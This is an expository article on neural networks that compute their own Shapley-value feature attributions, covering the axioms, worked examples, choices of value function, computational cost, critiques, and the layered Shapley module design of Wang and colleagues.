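# Neural networks that compute their own Shapley-value explanations

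## Additive attributions and the Shapley value

A self-attributing neural network computes one number for each input feature and adds these numbers up to get its prediction. Each number is an attribution, which is how much one feature contributed to one prediction. For example, a network that scores loan applicants might attribute +40 points to an applicant's long credit history and −15 to her instalment debt. Her score would be a fixed starting value plus all such attributions. Most attributions in practice come from post-hoc explanation, in which someone trains a model first and then runs a separate procedure to estimate each feature's contribution.

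The best-known post-hoc attributions are based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to unify several older attribution methods and named the result SHAP. A few research groups have since tried to build networks that add up Shapley values to produce their output. Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, computed the values in the network's layers. Sun, Zhu and Xiong (2023), in *Towards Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shapley Additive Self-Attribution*, and Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, instead trained networks to produce them.

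### Why the additive form needs a constraint

Sun and colleagues write the form that all these networks share, for an input x with n features, as

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁(x) + φ₂(x) + … + φₙ(x).

The constant φ₀ is the same for every input, and φᵢ(x) is the attribution of feature i. Each φᵢ can depend on the whole input, not only on xᵢ, which allows a deep network to compute it. The model computes its prediction from the attributions, so raising one of them by 3 raises the prediction by 3. Changing a post-hoc attribution doesn't change the prediction, because the model produces its output without using it.

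The additive form alone does not make the attributions meaningful, because any predictor F can be written in it. With n features, setting φ₀ = 0 and φᵢ(x) = F(x)/n satisfies the form exactly, but every feature then receives the same attribution, including features that F never uses. Giving all of F(x) to the first feature and zero to the rest also satisfies the form. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) likewise note that giving a trained network a separate structure for explicit contributions does not ensure meaningful ones, since its intermediate values may encode spurious correlations or depend on interactions among features. Sun and colleagues therefore include a constraint on the attributions in their definition of the model class, and the meaning of an additive explanation depends on that constraint.

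Two earlier designs choose it very differently. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) propose the self-explaining neural network, which starts from linear regression, where feature i contributes a coefficient θᵢ times its value xᵢ. They let a neural network compute the coefficients separately for each input, so that f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, or θ(x)ᵀh(x) if another network h first turns raw inputs such as pixels into a few higher-level concepts. They acknowledge that without further constraints this model is no easier to interpret than any other deep network. During training, they therefore penalize the gap between the coefficients and the gradient of f, so that θᵢ(x) approximates how fast the output changes when feature i changes a little.

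That penalty has to be a compromise. If the coefficients on raw features equalled the gradient at every input, f would satisfy f(x) = x·∇f(x) everywhere, and a function that is smooth around zero can do that only if it is linear. The weight on the penalty therefore sets how much non-linearity the designer gives up to get coefficients that behave like slopes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge this trade-off.

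The more restrictive design in *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) gives each feature its own small network, which receives only that feature, and adds up the outputs. The attribution of feature i then depends on xᵢ alone, so a reader can plot it as a curve. Agarwal and colleagues correctly call these curves an exact description of how the model computes a prediction. Neural additive models belong to an older statistical family, the generalized additive models, which are sums of functions of one feature each.

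The drawback of an additive model is that no feature can change the effect of another. How much this matters varies with the data. On intensive-care mortality, Agarwal and colleagues report an area under the curve (higher is better) of 0.830 for the additive model and 0.832 for an unrestricted deep network, a gap well within the spread between test runs. On California house prices, the additive model's root-mean-square error was 0.562, about 14 per cent worse than the deep network's 0.492.

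Ji and colleagues list many other constraints that designers have tried since, such as requiring attention weights to sum to one or limiting how many features can contribute. Unlike most of them, the Shapley constraint allows interactions of any order and specifies how to divide them among features.

### The game and the formula

Applying the rule requires describing a prediction as a game. The players are the n features, which form the set N. A coalition is any subset S of N, and its members count as present. The value function v maps each coalition S to the model's output when only the features in S are known. Ordinary models cannot run with missing features, so v needs a convention for handling them. The simplest convention replaces each absent feature with a fixed value, its baseline, and runs the model on this masked input. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for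 Model Explanation*, call the resulting attributions Baseline Shapley.

When feature i joins a coalition S, the output changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the marginal contribution of i to S. This amount usually depends on which features are already in S, so the Shapley value of i is the mean of its marginal contributions over every order in which the features can join one at a time.

A small function makes the procedure concrete. Let

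f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ + 6x₁x₂x₃,

let the input be (1, 1, 1), and let the baseline of every feature be 0. With all three features present the output is 11. With x₁ alone it is 2, with x₁ and x₂ it is 5, with x₁ and x₃ it is 2 again, and every coalition without x₁ yields 0. Three features can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | x₁ adds | x₂ adds | x₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 2 | 3 | 6 |
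| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

Each row sums to 11, and so do the averages. Feature x₁ adds 2 when it comes first but 11 when it comes last, because it then switches on all three terms at once.

The marginal contribution of a feature depends on which features came before it and not on the sequence in which they came, so many orders repeat the same number. If the coalition S came before i, its |S| members can stand in |S|! sequences, and the n − |S| − 1 features after i can stand in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. Grouping the n! orders in this way gives the usual formula:

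φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

For x₁ in the example, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of two. The sum is 2/3 + 5/6 + 2/6 + 11/3, which is 5.5 as before.

### The four axioms

The standard reason for dividing the 11 among the three features by averaging over orders is that the resulting attributions satisfy four conditions, which Sun and colleagues state for self-attributing networks. Efficiency requires the attributions to sum to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the full output and the output with nothing present. Symmetry requires two features to receive equal attributions if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them. Nullity requires a feature that never changes the value of any coalition to receive zero. Linearity requires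 that if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. As *Asymmetric Shapley Values* (2019) points out, linearity means that one can explain an ensemble that averages several models by averaging the explanations of its members.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves this using unanimity games, in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains every member of some set T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T add nothing to any coalition's earnings, so by nullity they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency each share is 1/|T|. Every game can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, so linearity extends the result to every game.

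The function above is already in this form at the input (1, 1, 1): it is 2 times the game for {x₁}, plus 3 times the game for {x₁, x₂}, plus 6 times the game for all three features. Feature x₁ therefore receives 2 + 3/2 + 6/3 = 5.5, x₂ receives 3/2 + 6/3 = 3.5, and x₃ receives 6/3 = 2. An amount that appears only when several features are present together is called an interaction, and the Shapley value splits it evenly among those features.

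Each of the conditions is needed. The empty solution from before, equal shares for everyone, satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but not nullity. Taking the marginal contributions from one fixed order, say 2, 3 and 6 from the first row of the table, satisfies everything except symmetry. Lundberg and Lee derive the Shapley values from a different list of conditions. They replace linearity with consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature's marginal contribution stays the same or rises in every coalition. They argue that this makes symmetry redundant, whereas *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) keeps a restricted form of symmetry among its conditions. The difference matters somewhat in practice, because Alkhatib and colleagues justify their training method by showing that its ideal solution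 meets Lundberg and Lee's conditions.

### What uniqueness leaves open

The theorem determines how to divide a given game, not how to obtain that game from the model. Lundberg and Lee state their version for a given mapping from present and absent features to actual inputs, and the 2025 proof likewise fixes the model, the input and the mapping in advance. Changing the baseline of x₁ in the example from 0 to 1 changes the Shapley values from 5.5, 3.5 and 2 to 0, 6 and 3, and each set satisfies all four axioms for its own game. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude from such cases that the many available value functions make the uniqueness result meaningless. That is a little too strong, since the result still rules out every other division of the chosen game, but they are right that it gives no reason to choose that game over another.

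A second limit is that Shapley values suit some uses of an attribution better than others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a model that multiplies d independent features, each with mean zero. If absent features are averaged out, the output stays at zero until the last feature is added, and every feature comes last equally often. Each feature therefore receives f(x)/d, whatever its own value. This same split made the unconstrained additive form look empty, but here it follows from the axioms. It is a defensible division of credit, because the product needs every factor, but it doesn't show which feature to change in order to move the prediction. Building Shapley values into a network does not remove this limit, because it comes from the values themselves.

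### The cost of exact values, and the usual ways around it

The formula uses v for every coalition, and n features have 2ⁿ coalitions, so each additional feature doubles the number of model evaluations. Three features require 8 evaluations and twelve require 4,096. One of the standard test sets in this literature describes companies by 96 features, which would take about 8 × 10²⁸ evaluations for a single company. The whole calculation must also be repeated for each input, because the values are specific to that input.

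KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, is the usual way to estimate Shapley values for an arbitrary model. It samples coalitions of features, runs the model on the input with the features outside each coalition masked, and fits a linear function in which each present feature adds a fixed amount. With a particular weighting of the coalitions, the fitted amounts converge on the Shapley values as the sample grows. The method needs only the model's outputs, but it must fit a new linear function for each input.

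*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) avoids the repeated fitting by training a second network, the explainer, on the same kind of weighted error across many inputs and sampled coalitions. Once trained, the explainer estimates the Shapley values for a new input in one forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). For classifiers, Jethani and colleagues usually train a third network, the surrogate, to imitate the original model's predictions on masked inputs.

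Jethani and colleagues compared KernelSHAP and FastSHAP by attribution error, the distance between reported attributions and the Shapley values of the value function in use. They took their reference values from KernelSHAP run until it converged. On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per input to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single pass. Pairing each sampled coalition with its complement reduced this to between 250 and 1,000. Explaining 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, took about 454 minutes with KernelSHAP and 0.04 minutes with FastSHAP. Training FastSHAP took another 694 minutes, so on these figures it saves time overall only when there are more than roughly 1,500 images to explain.

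Researchers cannot compute reference Shapley values for images at this scale, so they use a removal test instead. They rank the features by attribution, remove them from the top or the bottom of the ranking, and measure how the prediction changes. If the ranking is good, removing the top features should damage the prediction quickly, and keeping only those features should preserve it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an early version of this test to assess faithfulness, meaning that the features with high attributions are the ones whose removal lowers the probability of the predicted class.

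Jethani and colleagues ran the test in both directions and summarised each as the area under an accuracy curve. When they removed the top-ranked parts of CIFAR-10 images, FastSHAP scored 0.42 and KernelSHAP with the same surrogate scored 0.54, where lower is better. When they kept only the top-ranked parts, KernelSHAP did better, scoring 0.86 to FastSHAP's 0.78, where higher is better. The ranking of two explanations of the same classifier can therefore depend on the direction of the test, and neither direction measures attribution error.

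### Generalized additive models already contain their Shapley values

For one class of models the exponential cost disappears. Suppose f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), and write bᵢ for the baseline of feature i. When feature i joins a coalition, the term fᵢ(bᵢ) becomes fᵢ(xᵢ) and every other term stays as it was. The marginal contribution is fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ) whichever features came before, and the average of a constant is that constant:

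φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ).

For f = 2x₁ + x₂² at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 1), the Shapley values are 2 for x₁ and 9 − 1 = 8 for x₂. They sum to 10, the difference between the output at the input (11) and the output at the baseline (1).

Wang and colleagues give the Shapley value in an additive model as fᵢ(xᵢ), which is correct when each function is zero at its baseline. Neural additive models come close to this by design. Agarwal and colleagues shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, and collect the remainder in one constant. The height of the curve is then the Shapley value if absent features are averaged over those data. For linear models, a special case, Lundberg and Lee assume independent features and obtain wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the coefficient times the feature's difference from its mean. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt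 and von Luxburg (2022) prove that Shapley values recover the component functions of any generalized additive model, even when features are dependent, provided that the value function sets the present features by intervention rather than conditioning on them.

When a model includes interactions, the Shapley value of a feature includes a share of each interaction the feature takes part in, so it is no longer a function of that feature alone. In the running example, with the baseline still at zero, the value of x₁ at a general input is 2x₁ + 1.5x₁x₂ + 2x₁x₂x₃. At x₁ = 1 it can be 2, 5.5 or another number, depending on x₂ and x₃, so no single curve can represent it. A neural additive model meets the Shapley constraint automatically because it leaves out the interactions that make the constraint hard to meet.

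### Reasons for building the values in

In nearly every proposal for a self-attributing network, the first stated reason is speed. The network returns its prediction and attributions in the same forward pass, while KernelSHAP needs hundreds or thousands of further evaluations for each input. The advantage over FastSHAP is smaller because a trained explainer is also fast, but the self-attributing design avoids the second round of training. Some of this saving is offset by extra work in training the predictor itself or by restrictions on its architecture.

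Wang and colleagues put more emphasis on controlling the attributions during training. A post-hoc explanation is computed after training, so it cannot influence what the model learns. If the network computes the attributions internally, a designer can add a penalty on them to the training objective, for instance to favour attributions that are concentrated on few features or vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels. This penalty changes the predictor as well as the explanation, whereas smoothing a finished heat map leaves the predictor unchanged.

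Alkhatib and colleagues object that a separate learned explainer always demands further data, time and resources. An organisation using FastSHAP in its usual form has to maintain a classifier, a surrogate and an explainer, and to retrain the surrogate and explainer whenever it replaces the classifier. Sun and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods must simulate missing features with hand-picked reference values or random replacements, and so may query the model on inputs unlike any real data. Their own network accepts any subset of features directly, so its output for a subset serves as the value function. Avoiding these problems does not by itself make the attributions correct, because a network that only learns to approximate its Shapley values can produce attributions that sum exactly to its prediction but divide it wrongly among the features.

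## What it means for a feature to be absent

An attribution is right or wrong only relative to a value function, and the same model can have many value functions. The designer of a network that outputs Shapley values must therefore choose what the model computes when some features are unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, says this is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

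### Three value functions

Let x_S stand for the values of the features in coalition S, and let S̄ stand for the features outside it. Baseline replacement sets every absent feature to a fixed value from a vector b:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_S̄).

The marginal expectation fills in the absent features from random inputs X in the data and averages the outputs:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)].

To estimate it, a program picks a row of the data, copies the absent features from that row while keeping x_S, runs the model, and repeats this for many rows. The rows need not resemble x in any way. The conditional expectation averages only over inputs that agree with x on the known features:

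v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

For the full coalition, all three equal f(x). For the empty coalition, the marginal and conditional expectations both equal the model's average output, so they can differ only for coalitions that contain some but not all of the features, and only if the features depend on one another. Many papers call the marginal expectation interventional and the conditional expectation observational.

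The marginal game is the average of the baseline games that use each row of data as the baseline. Shapley values are linear in the game, so the marginal Shapley values are the average of the baseline Shapley values. Using the mean of the data as a single baseline takes less computation, but it gives the same Shapley values only for some models, such as linear ones. For example, if f(x) = x² and x is −1 or 1 with equal probability, f(x) is 0 at the mean of x, but its average value is 1.

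The conditional expectation is much harder to compute because d features have 2ᵈ coalitions, and each needs its own conditional distribution. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) lists several workarounds, such as fitting a multivariate normal distribution to the data or training an autoencoder to fill in the missing values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, but KernelSHAP draws values for the absent features without regard to the known ones, so it estimates the marginal version. The most widely used software for Shapley explanations has therefore reported values for a different game from the one that defines SHAP.

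### The convention in each network

The networks of Wang and colleagues use baseline replacement, and the reference values for the input depend on the application. The deep version also computes Shapley values between layers, where the reference is always zero.

*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) builds a network from units that each represent an interaction among a set of features. Absent features are set to a baseline of zero, and a unit outputs zero if any feature in its set is absent. For images, the network first applies a convolution, a pooling step and a function that sets negative numbers to zero. The players are locations in the resulting feature map, and a location is absent when all its channels are zero. The attributions therefore belong to locations in that map, and setting a location to zero isn't the same as blacking out pixels in the picture.

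ViaSHAP, a network by Alkhatib and colleagues, replaces absent features with baseline values by default, though they also describe a version that uses marginal expectations. They standardise the features to centre on zero, so a baseline of zero is roughly the average case.

SASANet uses its own output on a feature subset S as the value function, v(S) = f(x_S). Sun and colleagues train this output to match the average label of cases that have the same values for the features in S, so it resembles a conditional expectation of the label rather than of an existing model's output.

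### Two features that are always equal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a small example in which the choice changes the answer. Two binary features are always equal, and the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occur half the time. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores the second feature. At the input (1, 1), the coalitions have the following values:

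| Value function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The marginal and conditional rows differ only in v({2}), the value when x₂ alone is known. In the marginal game, x₁ is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average output is 0.5. In the conditional game, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the output is 1. The second feature then adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, an average of 0.25.

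Janzing and colleagues explain that giving a non-zero attribution to a feature the model ignores does not violate nullity, because nullity applies to the game and not to f. In the conditional game, the second player changes the value of a coalition, so the Shapley value is correct for that game. They still want unused features to receive zero, so they conclude that the conditional game is the wrong one.

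### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal expectation with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the program, and argue that an explanation of the program should describe what happens when those numbers change. Setting one number by hand does not affect the others, even if the real attributes are strongly related, so the others keep their ordinary distribution. Averaging the program's output over that distribution gives the marginal expectation. The argument relies only on the fact that a program's inputs cause its output, so it requires no causal knowledge about the outside world.

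Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, they objected that the marginal game evaluates the model at points where no data lie and can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features. For example, with the two equal features, the model g = 11x₁ − 10x₂ has the same output as x₁ on every input that occurs. At (1, 1), the marginal game gives attributions of 5.5 and −5, while the conditional game again gives 0.25 to each. The large numbers describe g accurately, since it would output 11 at (1, 0), but that input never occurs.

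Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice of how to treat an absent feature depends on the explanation's purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so the explanation should be "true to the model". A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about one fitted model and wants an explanation that is "true to the data".

For the loan case, they trained a logistic regression on data from a peer-to-peer lender to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their means one after another, and tracked the predicted log-odds of default. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one. This result is almost guaranteed, because a feature's marginal Shapley value in a linear model is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the feature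 moves to its mean.

The gene experiment is more informative. Chen, Janizek and colleagues used gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking because it credited genes the Lasso had dropped.

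Changing the model gave about the same benefit as using conditional Shapley values. An elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, did about as well with marginal Shapley values as the Lasso did with conditional ones. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional expectations took six hours. This suggests that training a self-attributing network can determine how correlated features share credit, without changing the value function.

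Credit for unused features can also be useful in an audit. In a model of five-year mortality that did not use body mass index, the conditional game still attributed part of the prediction to body mass index because it correlates with features in the model. The same effect could reveal that a model relies on proxies for a sensitive attribute, although Chen, Janizek and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis would also find those proxies.

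*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the dispute as ongoing, and *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a decomposition to unify the two versions. Chen, Janizek and colleagues take the most convincing position, since the two games address different questions. They think the marginal game suits most uses of explanation for a fixed model, and their reason also applies to a self-attributing network that is presented as showing how it reached its own output.

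### How each choice goes wrong

With baseline replacement, a feature equal to its baseline always receives zero, because replacing it changes nothing and so all its marginal contributions are zero. On images of white digits on a black background with a baseline of zero, the black pixels never receive credit, even though the empty centre of a handwritten 0 helps to distinguish it from an 8. If the baseline is the average, a patient with average blood pressure gets a zero for blood pressure even when the model treats that reading as strong evidence of health. The zero is defensible as a comparison with the baseline, but it does not mean that the feature is unimportant.

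The marginal expectation reduces this problem by averaging over many baselines, but its attributions still depend on how rare a value is. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. If the first is 2 with probability p and the second with probability q, their attributions at (2, 2) are 1 − p and 1 − q. They regard the difference as a failure of symmetry, since the model treats the features alike. Janzing and colleagues reply that the attributions divide the output's deviation from its average, and the rarer value does contribute more to that deviation.

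A more serious difficulty is that replacing features may produce inputs unlike any real data. Kumar and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a model with two independent features and a third that is always their product. Keeping the first two features while replacing the third produces inputs that break this rule. Such inputs never appeared in training, so the model's outputs for them depend on how it extrapolates, and those outputs still affect the attributions. Kumar and colleagues also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair.

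Janzing and colleagues partly answer this objection with their causal argument, since it is legitimate to ask what a program would do with an unusual input. But this does not help a reader who is interested only in inputs that occur. One compromise, reported in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, is to compute the marginal quantity only over replacements that stay close to the data.

The conditional game avoids impossible inputs, but its attributions depend on which features count as players. Suppose A and B are independent fair binary features and the model outputs A × B. The average output is 1/4. For the input (1, 1), it rises to 1/2 when either feature is known and to 1 when both are, so each feature's Shapley value is 3/8. If we add a feature C that always equals B, the model's predictions stay the same, but A's Shapley value rises to 5/12 and B and C receive 1/6 each. Together, B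 and C receive 1/3, less than the 3/8 that B had alone. Kumar and colleagues use the general form of this calculation to show that two fairness audits of the same function can disagree simply because one of them includes a redundant feature.

*Asymmetric Shapley Values* offers a remedy that drops the symmetry axiom and averages only over orders in which causes join before their effects. If B causes C, C adds nothing when it joins and receives zero. Kumar and colleagues state that A and B then keep their original values, which are 3/8 each in this example, but averaging equally over the three permitted orders gives 5/12 for A and 1/3 for B. They also object that the attributions depend on how much the analyst knows about the causes. This is a limitation, but an analyst who knows the causal direction has good reason to use that knowledge.

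Another failure can occur when a network processes incomplete inputs directly. Sun and colleagues point out that such a network might predict well on complete inputs but output zero whenever any feature is missing. The last feature added then contributes all of f(x), so each of the n features receives f(x)/n, the same equal split as in the product of independent features. A feature can receive this share even if changing its value never changes the prediction, because removing it still makes the output zero.

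A network can produce this outcome even if its Shapley values are guaranteed to be exact. If every unit in a HarsanyiNet covered every feature, the Shapley values would be exact, but every feature would get an equal share. Sun and colleagues prevent this in SASANet by training its outputs on subsets of features towards averages of the real labels, which gives partial coalitions meaningful values.

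### Objections to the Shapley value itself

Kumar and colleagues object to the linearity axiom as well as the choice of value function. They argue that the axiom, which they state in the simpler form of additivity, has little justification in this setting because the sum of two games has no clear meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook's description of it as mathematically convenient. One possible reply is that Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem derives the same values from consistency, without assuming additivity. Consistency is easier to defend as a condition on explanations because it does not refer to a sum of games.

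People usually want an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley values with an expectation as the value function explain why the output is f(x) rather than the average output. There may be no real case with that average output, so this comparison can be odd. Baseline replacement gives a clearer contrast because a designer can choose a specific reference case. The choice of baseline looks arbitrary in the mathematics, but it is part of the question being asked.

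Even a clear contrast does not show anyone what to change. Kumar and colleagues use the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with x drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible output, 2, while the average output is 0, so x, the only feature, has a Shapley value of 2. The positive value might encourage the person to raise x further, which would lower the output. The loan experiment only partly resolves this problem, because changing a feature in a linear model always has the same effect per unit, which is not guaranteed in a deep network.

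Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) define relevance logically in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. They show that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values and relevant features can have Shapley values of zero.

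Huang and Marques-Silva give the example of a classifier with three binary features that outputs x₂ when x₁ = 1 and x₃ when x₁ = 0. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0. The only minimal sufficient set consists of x₁ and x₂, so x₃ is irrelevant. If all eight inputs are equally likely, as they assume, the average output is 1/2, and the Shapley values are −1/4 for x₁, −3/8 for x₂ and 1/8 for x₃. The irrelevant feature x₃ receives a nonzero value because adding x₃ = 1 to a coalition that lacks x₁ raises the expected output.

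Setting every feature's baseline to zero makes the result worse, with Shapley values of −1/2, 0 and 1/2. The irrelevant x₃ now ties with x₁ for the largest attribution in magnitude, and x₂ receives zero because it equals its baseline, even though changing x₂ would change the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the objection by proving that irrelevant features can rank above relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

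Logical relevance and the Shapley value measure different things. A feature's logical relevance depends on which sets of features, once fixed, guarantee this output. The Shapley value averages over every order in which features could become known, so it includes situations in which x₁ is still unknown. Both calculations are correct, but Huang and Marques-Silva are right that a person who reads a high attribution as the reason for the classifier's decision may be looking at a feature with no bearing on it.

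A different value function removes the conflict. Huang and Marques-Silva define a function on feature sets that equals 1 if the set is sufficient and 0 if it is not. With this function as v, a feature outside every minimal sufficient set never changes the value of a coalition, so its Shapley value is zero by nullity. In the example, the Shapley values become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. However, Huang and Marques-Silva argue that no Shapley-style score that respects relevance is likely to have an efficient algorithm, even for a class of circuits where ordinary Shapley values can be computed efficiently. The function also cannot be used for additive self-attribution. The full set of features is always sufficient, so the attributions would sum to 1 for every input and could not produce a prediction.

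### When training includes masked inputs

In a post-hoc explanation, the value function is chosen after the model is trained. When a network is trained on masked inputs, each training step can change its output on partial coalitions as well as on complete inputs, so the value function is learned as part of the model. FastSHAP's surrogate is also a learned value function, but it is a separate network, and the original classifier still makes the predictions.

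This weakens the objection about inputs unlike real data, because the network has learned what to output when features are missing. It can also reduce the difference between being true to the model and being true to the data. Suppose a network with a numerical output learns the example of the two equal features, with x₁ as the label, and reaches the correct average for every subset. Given x₂ alone, it outputs 0 or 1 to match x₂. At (1, 1) both attributions are 0.25, as in the conditional game, but the network now uses the second feature when the first is missing.

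Shapley values can also depend on whether missing features are averaged out in probabilities or in log-odds. For classification, Sun and colleagues train SASANet so that its output, converted to a probability, approaches the probability of the label given the known features. The value function is therefore the log-odds of an average probability, not an average of log-odds. If a missing feature could make the probability 0.99 or 0.5 with equal chance, the average probability is 0.745, which has log-odds of about 1.07, while the average of the two log-odds is about 2.30. A conditional game built afterwards from the network's scores on complete inputs would use 2.30, so it could give different Shapley values even if every probability were exact.

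A learned value function gives the designer more freedom than a fixed one. Two networks can agree on every complete input and still have different Shapley values because they treat masked inputs differently. Their ordinary test accuracy would be the same. Someone could therefore hide a feature's influence by training the network to give suitable outputs on masked inputs, so an auditor would need to check those outputs as well.

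The meaning of the partial outputs depends on their training target. SASANet's target comes from labels. In ViaSHAP, Alkhatib and colleagues run the network on masked inputs and subtract its output for the all-baseline input from each masked output. They then penalise the gap between this difference and the sum of the attributions for the features present. ViaSHAP uses labels only in the prediction loss on complete inputs. The penalty therefore encourages the attributions to agree with the masked outputs, but it does not require a masked output to be a good prediction from the remaining features.

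HarsanyiNet and the shallow network of Wang and colleagues produce exact Shapley values by virtue of their architecture, whatever the weights, so they need no separate training on masked inputs. When the shallow network's attributions are summed, the values of partial coalitions cancel, leaving only the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference values. The prediction loss therefore does not directly constrain the outputs for partial coalitions, although the division among features depends on them. The objection that masked inputs can be unlike real data applies fully to both designs.

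## Computing Shapley values inside each layer over small groups of features

Computing exact Shapley values takes few evaluations when a function has few inputs, with 4 needed for two features and 16 for four. Wang and colleagues build their Shapley Explanation Networks entirely from such small functions and compute each one's Shapley values by brute force during the forward pass. The shallow version adds up the results, and its attributions are exact. In the deep version, each layer takes the previous layer's attributions as its input. This lets the network learn more complicated functions, but its attributions are generally no longer the Shapley values of its output.

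### The Shapley transform and the Shapley module

The basic operation is the Shapley transform, which takes an input x and a function f and returns the Shapley values of f at x, replacing absent features with baseline values. If f has several outputs, each feature gets one Shapley value per output, so a classifier with ten classes gives each feature ten values. A feature can also have several components. In a colour image, Wang and colleagues treat each pixel position as one feature, so its red, green and blue values are always present or absent together.

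The transform alone does not reduce the exponential cost. The saving comes from the Shapley module, which applies the transform to an inner function that uses at most k features, where k is usually between 2 and 4. The inner function can be any neural network, provided that it receives only those features. The module runs it on all 2ᵏ combinations of actual and reference values. For a pair of features with inner function g and reference values r₁ and r₂, the first attribution is

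φ₁ = ½[g(x₁, r₂) − g(r₁, r₂)] + ½[g(x₁, x₂) − g(r₁, x₂)],

and φ₂ follows by exchanging the roles of the two features. Every feature outside the group receives zero without any computation, since g does not depend on it.

One such module can handle the first two terms of the running example. With g = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ and reference values of zero, the module evaluates g(0, 0) = 0, g(1, 0) = 2, g(0, 1) = 0 and g(1, 1) = 5. The attributions at (1, 1) are ½ × 2 + ½ × 5 = 3.5 for x₁ and ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5 for x₂.

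### Why the shallow network is exact

A shallow network runs many modules in parallel on different groups of features, which may overlap. It adds up each feature's attributions across the modules, then sums these totals to get its prediction. With 30 features and one module for every pair, the network has 435 modules and needs 1,740 evaluations of small inner networks. Computing Shapley values by brute force for an unrestricted function of 30 features would take more than a billion evaluations of the whole network.

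The axioms imply that the network's Shapley values are exact. Each module uses only its own k features, whereas the definition averages over orders of all n. Both give the same Shapley values for the module's inner function, because the other features add nothing to it wherever they appear in an order, and the k features appear in each relative order equally often. The network's output is the sum of the inner functions plus a constant, so by linearity each feature's Shapley value for the network is the sum of its Shapley values for the inner functions.

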